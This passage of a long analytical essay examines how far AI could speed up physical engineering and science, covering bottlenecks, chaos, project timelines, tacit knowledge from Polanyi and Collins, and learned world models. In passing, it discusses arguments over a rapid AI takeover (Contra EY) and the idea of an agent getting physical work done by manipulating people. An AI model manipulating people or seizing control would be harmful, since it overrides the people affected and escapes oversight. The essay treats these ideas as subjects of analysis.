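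Kelly is right that models leave things out, but the omissions are often harmless. Bridge engineers ignore individual atoms and still calculate the load on a girder accurately. Their models are reliable because earlier engineers tested many girders. Kelly's argument is much stronger for ageing, where nobody yet knows what a model can safely omit.

He also underestimates how much researchers can still learn from old results. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a component of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in other organisms. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, makes the more careful claim that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and better but does not produce new facts.

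Kelly still expects much from AI. In the earlier essay he thought a machine as smart as people was possible, perhaps before 2045, and he had no doubt that it would accelerate science. In the later essay he is more sceptical about superhuman AI, partly because he denies that intelligence has a single scale, but he also predicts much faster discovery, helped by machines that ask questions no person would think of.

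### What holds back a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of Kelly's argument but expects far faster progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one AI system. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would have no body, but it could control laboratory equipment and robots, order materials and direct people.

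Amodei borrows an idea from economics to judge what they could achieve. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project that is short of something else may similarly gain little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and people;
- data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them;
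- the complexity of some systems, which makes them chaotic or otherwise hard to predict;
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- the laws of physics, which limit how fast anything can travel and how densely engineers can pack a chip.

He expects intelligence to loosen some of these limits over time, though not those set by the laws of physics. Clever researchers might invent a cell test to replace a slow animal test, or build the larger collider that physicists need.

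Amodei predicts that such a system would produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many began as small projects that few people thought promising. Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

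This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. A scientist who makes several discoveries may have had a better laboratory as well as more skill. In hindsight, someone could clearly have tried CRISPR earlier, but it is harder to see the many equally plausible ideas that would have failed.

Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year. Some experiments have to follow others. If a project needs n rounds in sequence and each takes at least t days, the project takes at least n × t days, however many geniuses work on it. A larger workforce can run more projects at once, but it can't finish any of them in less than this minimum time.

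Amodei heads a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in high expectations for the technology. But he also thinks people will probably keep an advantage over AI in the physical world for a significant time, even after the "country of geniuses" arrives.

### Errors that nobody can remove

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect much slower change. They compare AI with electricity, and in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they say that calling it normal does not understate its impact. Kapoor expects that impact to unfold over decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Narayanan told Persuasion in an interview that everyone should take AI seriously, but he disputed claims that it would transform the world in a year or two.

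One of their reasons is that AI now has to learn by doing. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that developers have largely finished learning from the internet, so further improvement depends on people using AI in real work and finding out where it fails. People adopt technology slowly. He reports that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

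Another reason is irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that remains because the thing predicted is itself partly random. Suppose an outcome y depends on some measurements x and on chance, so that y = f(x) + e, where e averages zero and is independent of x. If a forecaster predicts g(x), the expected squared error is

(f(x) − g(x))² + Var(e).

A cleverer forecaster can reduce the first term by bringing g closer to f. The second term, the variance of e, is the same for everyone who has the same measurements, so it limits how accurate any forecaster can be. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to this limit in many fields. Chess is an exception, because both players can see the whole position.

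But what counts as chance depends on what the forecaster can measure. Two steel bolts from the same batch may break under different loads, and the difference looks random to someone who knows only the grade of steel. An ultrasound scan might reveal a crack in one. An agent with better sensors could therefore make more accurate predictions than people without being any smarter, although it would have to get the sensors to the bolts.

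Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that people can check, namely that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Professional forecasters still beat the bots in a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also put the best people slightly ahead but expected the machines to catch up in about six months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* questions how far the machines forecast independently. It cites a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system did as well as the market at predicting US interest-rate decisions, but leaned heavily on market prices to do so. (Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people.)

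Only a clear lead for the machines, not a tie, would refute the prediction. Even a clear lead would reveal little about steel or concrete, which are usually more predictable than elections.

### How chaos limits prediction

In some physical systems, prediction fails even if chance plays no part, because small uncertainties about the system's state grow exponentially. Such systems are called chaotic. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as an example. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days their forecasts are worse than a guess based on the usual climate.

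Imagine a small ball bouncing among pegs, as in a pinball machine, and suppose that each collision multiplies any error in its predicted position by k. An initial error ε grows to εkⁿ after n collisions. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of L, the prediction lasts for about

n = ln(L/ε) / ln k

collisions. The table shows the result for k = 5 and a tolerable error of one centimetre.

| Initial error in the ball's position | Collisions predicted |
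|---|---|
| 0.01 millimetres | 4.3 |
| 0.01 micrometres | 8.6 |
| 0.01 nanometres, less than the width of an atom | 12.9 |

Each row requires measurements a thousand times better than the row above but adds only about four collisions. More intelligence helps only if it leads to better measurements or a better model, and even then the gain is logarithmic. Heninger and Johnson add that quantum uncertainty limits how precisely anyone can measure, and that in some systems this uncertainty grows surprisingly quickly until it affects visible motion.

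Heninger and Johnson do not conclude that intelligence is useless in such systems. Even if nobody can say where one ball will go, it may be easy to predict how a thousand balls will spread out, which is often all an engineer needs. A bridge designer needs to know how strong the gusts are likely to get, not how hard the wind will blow on a particular afternoon in twenty years. But they warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They think this may be true of parts of human behaviour, which would make it harder for an agent to get physical work done by manipulating people.

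An agent that can act as well as predict can also cope with chaos by correcting errors while they are small. Suppose a controller measures the ball after every collision and nudges it back to within 0.01 millimetres of its intended path. The next collision increases the error to only 0.05 millimetres, and the controller corrects it again. The controller can keep the ball on course for a million collisions even though it cannot predict more than about four ahead. People balance a broom on one hand in much the same way.

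Control of this kind requires a fast and strong enough actuator, which nobody has for the weather. It also fails when an action cannot be corrected, as when a crew finds it has poured a pier in the wrong place. Engineers usually handle those cases by leaving a margin. For example, they make a girder stronger than their calculations require, so that a moderate error does no harm.

### How long engineering has taken

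People have completed some engineering projects very quickly. *Contra EY*, a forum essay that disputes Yudkowsky's expectation of a rapid AI takeover, cites several from a list by the businessman Patrick Collison. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War. The aeroplane in which Charles Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic took 60 days, and Apple had the iPod in shops 290 days after the first designs. Apollo 8 launched 134 days after NASA decided to send it around the Moon.

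*Contra EY* objects that these teams were building on decades of earlier work. The P-80 team could draw on about 40 years of flight, and the NASA team already had a Moon rocket. New technologies, the paper argues, took much longer: 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, 36 years from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine, and 63 years from an early submarine to one that could sink a warship. It concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could manage without human labour.

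These intervals are a poor guide to how long the work had to take. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. As a commenter on the essay points out, few people had a pressing reason to develop submarines for much of those 63 years. An agent that wanted a submarine could have started sooner, although it might still have had to wait for better engines and materials.

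*Contra EY* also cites research on computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Firms' effort to improve chips has risen 18-fold since 1971, while chip density has grown at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that cleverer agents would also find each further improvement harder. But firms kept up the pace by adding researchers, and agents that can copy themselves could do the same, as long as the research did not also require more and more factories and instruments.

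It is more useful to ask how much of a project's time went to thinking, how much to building and testing, and how much to waiting. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the total, and an agent can do it s times as fast as people can. If the stages follow one another and nothing else changes, the agent finishes the project sooner by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a bridge takes ten years, four of them spent on design and paperwork. An agent that did that work instantly would still need six years, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, it would need a project where thinking took at least 90% of the time, or it would have to find ways to shorten the rest.

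Nobody has published these shares for the projects on Collison's list, but the Covid vaccines give some indication. Moderna made its first batch 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Regulators took nine months to approve such vaccines, according to Amodei, who thinks two months would have been enough. So most of the time went to testing and approval, and even a perfect design on the first day could have saved only part of those 45 days.

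Manufacturing also causes delays. Another commenter quoted in *Contra EY* says that a chip factory takes about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips, even with all the machines in place. Buyers rarely notice because the factory makes the same chips continuously. A superintelligent agent might shorten the process considerably, but it would first have to design, build and install new machines.

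Large projects also tend to overrun. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and that 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Some of these projects missed their targets because of optimistic promises rather than slow work, so an agent that made honest forecasts would miss fewer targets without building anything faster. Flyvbjerg also blames rushed planning, which leads to expensive mistakes once construction has begun. If he is right, an agent that could plan more thoroughly and quickly would save time during construction as well as planning.

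### Better experiments and familiar designs

An agent can reduce the time it spends on experiments by running them in parallel or choosing them well. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recipes for concrete, exactly one of which is strong enough, and each test takes 28 days. Testing them one after another could take 77 years. With enough moulds and cement, she could test them all at once in 28 days. If each test could somehow rule out half of the remaining recipes, ten tests in sequence would take 280 days and use far less material.

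Real problems rarely divide so neatly. A good experimenter needs some theory about which recipes are alike, and often needs the results of one round to plan the next. Amodei expects AI to help by learning more from each round, and some laboratories already let AI systems choose and run experiments. But choosing experiments well doesn't shorten the 28 days the concrete takes to harden.

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much calculation can replace experiment when the data already exist. Finding a protein's shape used to require slow laboratory work, and AlphaFold often gives a good answer much faster. But it learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. *Contra EY* lists other limits of the 2020 version, such as its inability to predict complexes of several proteins. Later versions have overcome some of these limits. Designing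 a molecular factory that works the first time is still much harder than predicting a protein's shape.

Many physical tasks require no discovery. Kelly, Amodei and *Contra EY* mostly discuss new science or inventions, but a town that wants a bridge can use a standard design. Flyvbjerg and Gardner found that solar projects, which repeat the same simple units many times, overran their budgets by only 1% on average, compared with 120% for nuclear power stations. Binder's forecast of rapid growth also relies mainly on making more of existing kinds of machines. For such work, an agent mostly has to wait for materials and construction, as human builders do.

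### Estimating one technology at a time

How much delay matters therefore depends on what an agent is trying to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop, within a year or two, technologies such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

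Epoch AI proposes that researchers test such claims in three steps. They would define one technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources needed to develop the technology. The assumptions might include the number of AI workers, their speed and the actuators they control. Researchers could then vary the assumptions to see which ones change the estimate.

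Nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, but Epoch AI thinks it would still be informative to ask what a billion AIs, each as good as a top human expert, could do. If they could develop a technology within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs could too. If they probably could not, the exercise would at least show what people disagree about. The only public example Epoch AI knows of is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double within weeks.

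To show that people can reason usefully about machines nobody has built, Epoch AI cites the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In 1903 he argued from an equation that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. It gives a rocket's gain in speed as

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁),

where v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass after burning it. Because of the logarithm, adding more and more fuel helps less and less, so a fast exhaust is very valuable. Tsiolkovsky calculated that gunpowder would not be good enough but that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would.

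Epoch AI admits that it chose its successes with hindsight. In addition, Tsiolkovsky showed only that space travel was possible, whereas the proposal is about how long a technology would take. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, and no one could have used his equation to predict whether it would take five years or a hundred.

Time estimates would be easier to check for things people have already built, because researchers could compare them with the human record. They could go through the schedule of a completed bridge and mark which weeks the builders spent on design, on paperwork, on construction and on waiting for concrete to harden. That would give at least a rough upper limit on the time a faster mind could have saved on the same bridge with the same machines.

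## Whether machines can acquire tacit knowledge

A bridge's drawings and schedule record only part of what its builders knew. A foreman who can spot a bad batch of concrete by eye may never have explained how he does it. An artificial agent that learns mostly from what people have written or filmed might therefore lack know-how that ordinary tradesmen have, even if it reasoned as well as they do.

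How much this counts against the transfer claim depends on why the foreman's knowledge is missing from the record. Perhaps nobody asked him. He may also have learned it with his hands, or it may depend on standards that builders share but haven't written down.

### What people know but cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A swimmer, for example, coordinates complicated movements, though she may be wrong about what keeps her afloat.

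In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. A blindfolded person using a stick for the first time feels it jerking against his hand. With practice, he relies on the jerks without noticing them and attends to the objects at its far end. Concentrating on the details of a skill can ruin it, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

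Polanyi thought recognition worked in much the same way. The British police of his day had 550 slides of eyes, chins and other features from which a witness could put together a likeness. The result was only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn to recognise it at the bedside.

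His argument allows for some analysis of skills. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, but a learner who has practised each one still has to discover how to combine them. A teacher's instructions can't fully convey this, so the pupil has to learn the rest by his own efforts. This limit on instruction leaves open whether a machine could learn the rest by practising too.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

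In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins complains that Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than it is. Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, by what keeps people from putting it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could explain but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what a newcomer needs to be told. A machine could in principle acquire this knowledge, since people can make it explicit a bit at a time. In practice, though, a machine, like any newcomer, may not know what to ask.

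Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. The usual example, used by both Collins and Polanyi, is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle explain this kind too, and the engineers' bicycle-riding machine supports his view. But a machine needs a body to use such knowledge, and it has to learn which movements suit that body, so a perfect description of what ten fingers do would be of limited use to a gripper with two.

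Collective tacit knowledge, such as how to speak a language acceptably or ride in traffic, belongs to a society. Collins says he cannot foresee anyone making it explicit, although he allows that some genius might explain it tomorrow. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks it cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short of the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard is collective.

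In heavy industry, people often write such standards down. A drawing specifies how much a bolt's diameter may vary, and an inspector can measure it. Where there is no written standard, an agent could show people samples and ask whether they are good enough, as an apprentice baker does. Driverless taxis and language models also make collective knowledge seem more attainable than it did when Collins was writing. But conventions change, so a machine would need continuing contact with the people who follow them.

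A machine that reliably bakes acceptable bread is competent at baking, whether or not it knows anything. Collins denies that machines have any knowledge, because they do not share human social life, but that hardly matters for physical competence.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, so when someone fails at a task it can be hard to tell which kind was missing. Collins's own studies of laboratories help because they record in detail what the people who failed did not know.

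### Learning to build a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how seven British laboratories tried to build their own. The equipment was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Twice, people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. In *Changing Order* (1985), he added that scientists could not tell whether they had acquired the necessary expertise until they tried to build the laser.

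Personal contact supplied details that seemed too trivial to publish. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the laser's heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which resists changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

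But contact between laboratories could also mislead. One successful laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

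Some of the missing knowledge was simply secret. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered little. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

Collins conceded that someone might reinvent the laser without help, and that this new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well. Later articles were also more detailed. One included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but when an American group decided to follow it, they first telephoned the authors about the tolerances.

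The laboratories seem to have lacked mostly relational knowledge, since the length of a lead is easy to state once someone knows that it matters. A machine that had read only the early articles would probably have failed as the physicists did. With photographs of every working and non-working laser as well, it might have spotted the difference sooner than they did.

### Making sapphire ring

Collins's second case depended more on skill. The quality factor of a material, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting value after

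t = Q / (πf)

seconds. For a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second, a Q of 10⁸ means that this takes about 13 minutes.

Collins (2000) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that a team at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years to have measured Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ in sapphire. Physicists elsewhere wanted to use sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷.

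The difficulty is that the crystal has to hang from something. Energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the crystal seem worse than it is, according to

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(apparatus).

If the true Q of a crystal is 4 × 10⁸ and a group measures 5 × 10⁷, seven eighths of the lost energy is escaping through the apparatus.

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a piece of sapphire that Chekhov had left with them. When they reported their failure, he checked his notebooks and told them the piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with a different piece, and after a week's work they measured a Q of more than 10⁸. One of the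 group soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The two groups had worked quite differently.

| | Glasgow before the visits | Chekhov |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping out air before a run | About 2.5 hours | About half as long |
| Length of the suspension | Similar to that in a full-scale detector | As short as possible |
| Material | Steel piano wire | Fine silk thread, with tungsten wire for a final measurement |
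| Grease | A laboratory grease | Lard or grease from his skin |
| Accepting a result | After several runs in a morning agreed | After days of tiny adjustments |

Most of these differences are easy to write down, and the Moscow team had already published the advice about fat. But nobody could say exactly how much to use. The thread stuck and slipped if there was too little grease, and the crystal wobbled if there was too much. One of the Glasgow physicists could judge from the ring of grease on a crystal that there was probably not quite enough, but he could only say that he had a feel for it. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the Glasgow group adopted this method but found that only some people had the right kind of skin.

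A few days in Moscow also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian results were real, and this trust kept them going through months of failure. Collins suggests that scientists should publish how many attempts a measurement took and how often it still fails. An artificial agent could use the same information to decide whether another hundred attempts are worthwhile.

Highly trained physicists in Glasgow could not repeat the measurement at first, so humans as well as machines can lack tacit knowledge. Personal contact may not be necessary to acquire it, since an Australian group briefly reported an independent success in July 1999.

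The task suits a machine in one respect, because every run produces a score, the Q, which mistakes tend to lower. An agent could therefore vary the thread, clamp and grease and keep whatever raised the Q. But a run took at least an hour and a half even with Chekhov's quicker pumping, so a thousand runs on one apparatus would take more than two months, running continuously.

### Zeiss's mirrors

Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, thinks that much industrial knowledge is both tacit and spread across many people. His main example is the mirrors Zeiss makes for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. He writes that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. On a mirror half a metre across, the bump would be roughly 0.6 nanometres high, or a few atoms.

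According to Smith, nobody knows how Zeiss makes its mirrors, including the people who work there. Each employee has a different set of small tricks, often without being aware of them. His evidence is that China has not copied the mirrors, although it could have hacked Zeiss for a blueprint or paid former employees to explain the process.

The failure to copy Zeiss's mirrors could have causes other than a lack of tacit knowledge. A rival would also need suitable machines, materials and suppliers, and instruments that could detect a bump a few atoms high so that it could be removed. Smith's claim that nobody knows how to make the mirrors is also too strong. Zeiss makes them repeatedly, so its staff must know enough between them to run the process and train newcomers. Collins's studies are better evidence about tacit knowledge, because he interviewed people who had failed and identified specific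 things they had been missing.

Even if Smith is right about Zeiss, it may still be possible to explain the tricks he describes. Collins discusses habits that craftsmen pass on before anyone realises they are important, such as the choice of varnish that Stradivarius taught his apprentices. People can often explain such habits once they understand the process better. If the knowledge at Zeiss is mostly of this kind, the obstacle for a machine is getting access to the factory and working out which habits matter.

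### Skills that nobody programmed

In 2003, the economist David Autor, with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, argued that a machine can perform a task only by following explicit programmed rules. If people cannot state the rules for a skill, it seems to follow that no programmer can give the skill to a machine. Autor later introduced the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating tasks that people understand only tacitly.

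Autor considered two ways around the paradox, according to a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the skill is no longer necessary, as Amazon did for its Kiva warehouse robots, or let a machine learn the skill from examples. Autor doubted that either method was as impressive as it seemed. The first method has since become less restrictive. Binder notes that Amazon now has more than a million robots, and that they move among warehouse workers instead of being fenced off from them.

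Progress with the second method has been greater. In a common form of machine learning, a programmer chooses a flexible function f with adjustable parameters θ and has a computer search for the parameters that make

Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Each xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is the right answer for it, and L is a penalty for getting it wrong. The programmer does not need to know how people do the task.

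Computers now recognise faces, one of Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge. Language models write acceptable sentences, an ability that Collins in 2000 thought people could pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Engineers mostly cannot work out the rules behind these skills from the trained parameters, so the skills remain tacit in a sense. But engineers can copy them exactly to another machine, unlike a craftsman teaching an apprentice.

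Polanyi's paradox is therefore no longer a general reason to think that machines cannot acquire a skill. The availability of suitable examples matters more. There are many photographs of faces online, but hardly any photographs of greasy rings on sapphire crystals paired with the Q that each ring produced.

Binder replies that remote work also requires tacit knowledge, so an AGI that could do all remote work would almost certainly have to be good at acquiring it. Collins's paper on the laser supports the premise. He points out that even solving an equation depends on unstated rules about how to use the symbol x, which nobody learns from a list. Language models can solve equations, so they have evidently picked up such rules.

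However, people leave plenty of written examples when they do algebra and almost none when they handle silk thread. Binder's argument is a good reason to think that being tacit does not by itself prevent machines from acquiring know-how, but a weaker reason to think that a system trained for desk work would already have the know-how of a trade. He also doubts that existing text and video lack as much of this know-how as critics assume, but he defers that argument.

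### Recording people at work

Smith proposes to produce the missing examples by recording people at work. He has in mind firms outside China that refine rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have had four decades to make small improvements to the chemistry. An American refiner could give its workers smart glasses and sensor gloves and install sensors throughout the plant. An AI system would then combine the data and suggest many small changes. Most might fail, but the firm could quickly adopt the ones that worked and try again.

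Smith thinks this would depend more on how much data the system could handle than on how clever it was. He expects it to help lagging firms catch up and leading firms improve faster.

The proposal is promising where a plant can measure its results quickly and a failed trial is cheap. But the American workers in his example lack their Chinese competitors' know-how, so recording them would not capture it. The system would have to rediscover that know-how by experiment, which would bring back the delays that Kelly and Amodei describe.

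Recordings of skilled workers would also have gaps. Sensors capture only what somebody decided to measure, and a camera pointed at Chekhov would not have recorded the chemistry of his skin. If a worker always does something the same way, the recordings cannot show whether it matters, because they contain no examples of the worker doing it differently. Someone would have to vary the habit deliberately and see what happens. Skilled workers may not want to cooperate, particularly if they expect the recordings to be used to replace them.

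### Advice from a language model

If machines have learned much of this practical know-how from text, they should be able to help beginners with physical work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with either language models or only the internet.

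The trial's main outcome was whether participants completed a whole series of tasks. Only 5.2% of those with language models did, compared with 6.6% of those without. The groups were roughly equal in size, and these percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial was very unlikely to detect a modest difference on this measure.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the separate tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have more than doubled the success rate or reduced it by about a quarter.

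A language model in this trial was rather like the informants who knew all the details of the laser but had never built one. It could answer questions, but a beginner may not know which details to mention or may lack the practice to carry out a correct answer. The result fits the view that written knowledge is not enough for skilled laboratory work, though it is too imprecise to settle the matter. In the robot-dog experiment, the novices with a language model did better than their rivals, but much of their work was programming, which people document unusually well.

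The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026. More importantly, the trial measured how well machines advise people, whereas the transfer claim is about machines that do the work themselves. An agent controlling its own equipment would not have to put its know-how into words for a beginner, but it would need sensors and actuators good enough for the job.

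Researchers could test such an agent on a measurement like the one in Glasgow. They would give the agent and a group of physicists new to the technique the same articles, crystals, apparatus and number of runs, then have both work with an experienced experimenter for a week. The Qs each reached before that week would indicate how much they could learn from the written record, and any improvement afterwards would indicate how much they had learned from the experimenter.

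## Whether artificial agents can predict the physical world well enough to act in it

An agent trying to raise the Q of a sapphire crystal would need fewer runs if it could guess the effect of a thinner thread beforehand. World models provide such guesses by predicting the effects of an agent's actions. People new to operating a crane already have a model of how a hanging load swings, but a system that matched them only at desk work might not.

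Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. An agent can plan with a model only if the model takes a proposed action as an input. For example, a model that only continues a video cannot show what would happen if a robot pushed harder.

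### Choosing a push

Suppose a robot has to move a block 30 centimetres to a target by shoving it and letting it slide. The robot first encodes the camera image as a short list of numbers, such as the block's position. It then predicts where the block would stop after each of several possible shoves, carries out the shove that it predicts will leave the block closest to the target, and takes another image.

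From earlier practice, the robot has learned that a shove at v metres per second moves the block 17v² centimetres.

| Speed of the shove | Predicted slide | Predicted miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 24.5 cm | 5.5 cm short |
| 1.3 m/s | 28.7 cm | 1.3 cm short |
| 1.4 m/s | 33.3 cm | 3.3 cm too far |

The robot chooses 1.3 metres per second. But this table is rougher than the one it practised on, so the block slides only 15v² centimetres and stops more than 4 centimetres short. The camera shows the gap, and the robot plans again with the same faulty model. This time it chooses 0.5 metres per second, which leaves the block less than a centimetre from the target. It could also learn from the first miss by changing the 17 in its formula to 15.

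In a learned world model, nobody writes the formula. Developers collect recordings of images o and actions a, and train an encoder E and a predictor F together to make

Σ ‖F(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²

small. In other words, the encoding predicted from the present image and action should be close to the encoding of the next image. There is a useless way to achieve this, which is to give every image the same encoding, so developers have to add something to the training that prevents it. To plan, the agent encodes a picture of the goal and looks for the action whose predicted result comes closest.

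Other developers train models to predict every pixel of the next image. People can inspect the resulting video, but the model has to reproduce details, such as the grain of the table, that hardly affect where the block goes. *Embodied AI Agents*, a paper by researchers at Meta, makes a similar criticism of language models, arguing that predicting the next token or pixel suits creative work but captures too much detail and misses what planning requires. Meta was developing an alternative, so its researchers had a stake in this argument.

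### Text, video and a child's eyes

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text does not contain enough information about the physical world for a machine to learn how it works. In 2024 he estimated that the text used to train a large language model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours. But if her two million optic nerve fibres each carry ten bytes a second, they have delivered

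16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes,

about 50 times as much as the text. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know about the world by observing and interacting with it, and that no system trained on text alone will reach human-level intelligence.

The factor of 50 depends heavily on its assumptions. In later talks LeCun assumed about one byte a second per fibre and a larger collection of text, which made the two totals roughly equal. Bytes also measure the size of a signal, not how much a learner can get out of it. Successive views of a quiet room are nearly identical, whereas a sentence about what happens to dropped glasses summarizes many observations. Madeleine, the patient Sacks described, was blind from birth and still learned a great deal about the world. A more persuasive argument than the byte comparison is that people rarely write down what everyone can see,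 such as how far a block slides on a rough table.

Video might fill this gap. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that Meta's researchers first trained on more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), models in this family learn by predicting encodings of the hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. Meta's researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach the model what a robot's actions do.

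They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories, without training it for the tasks there. Given pictures of the desired result, the system planned actions that let the arms pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. It used the same basic method as the robot with the block.

This result bears on the practice thesis, the view that an agent can acquire a physical skill only by acting. Internet videos, like the view from the carriage in Held and Hein's kitten experiment, do not connect movement with the viewer's own actions, so the model also needed the robot recordings. It apparently needed far fewer hours of recordings than of videos, which suggests that a machine can gain most of its experience by watching. But picking up and putting down objects requires much less skill than most trades, so welding or plumbing might require a larger share of active practice.

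Predicting longer activities is harder. In a test on kitchen videos, the model had to anticipate a person's next action. It scored 39.7%, better than any earlier system, on a measure of whether the right action was among its five best guesses. *Embodied AI Agents* also reports trouble with long plans. On a benchmark by Meta's researchers, language models and image generators were ineffective at planning, while models that combine vision and language did better but still produced faulty plans.

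By 2026, some models blurred the distinction between predicting the world, simulating interactions and generating actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes these as "world-action models".

### Orbits without a law of force

A model can predict familiar events very well and still be of little use for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on the motion of planets, which follows a known law. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of each planet's next position accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

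Newton's law explains these orbits by a force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

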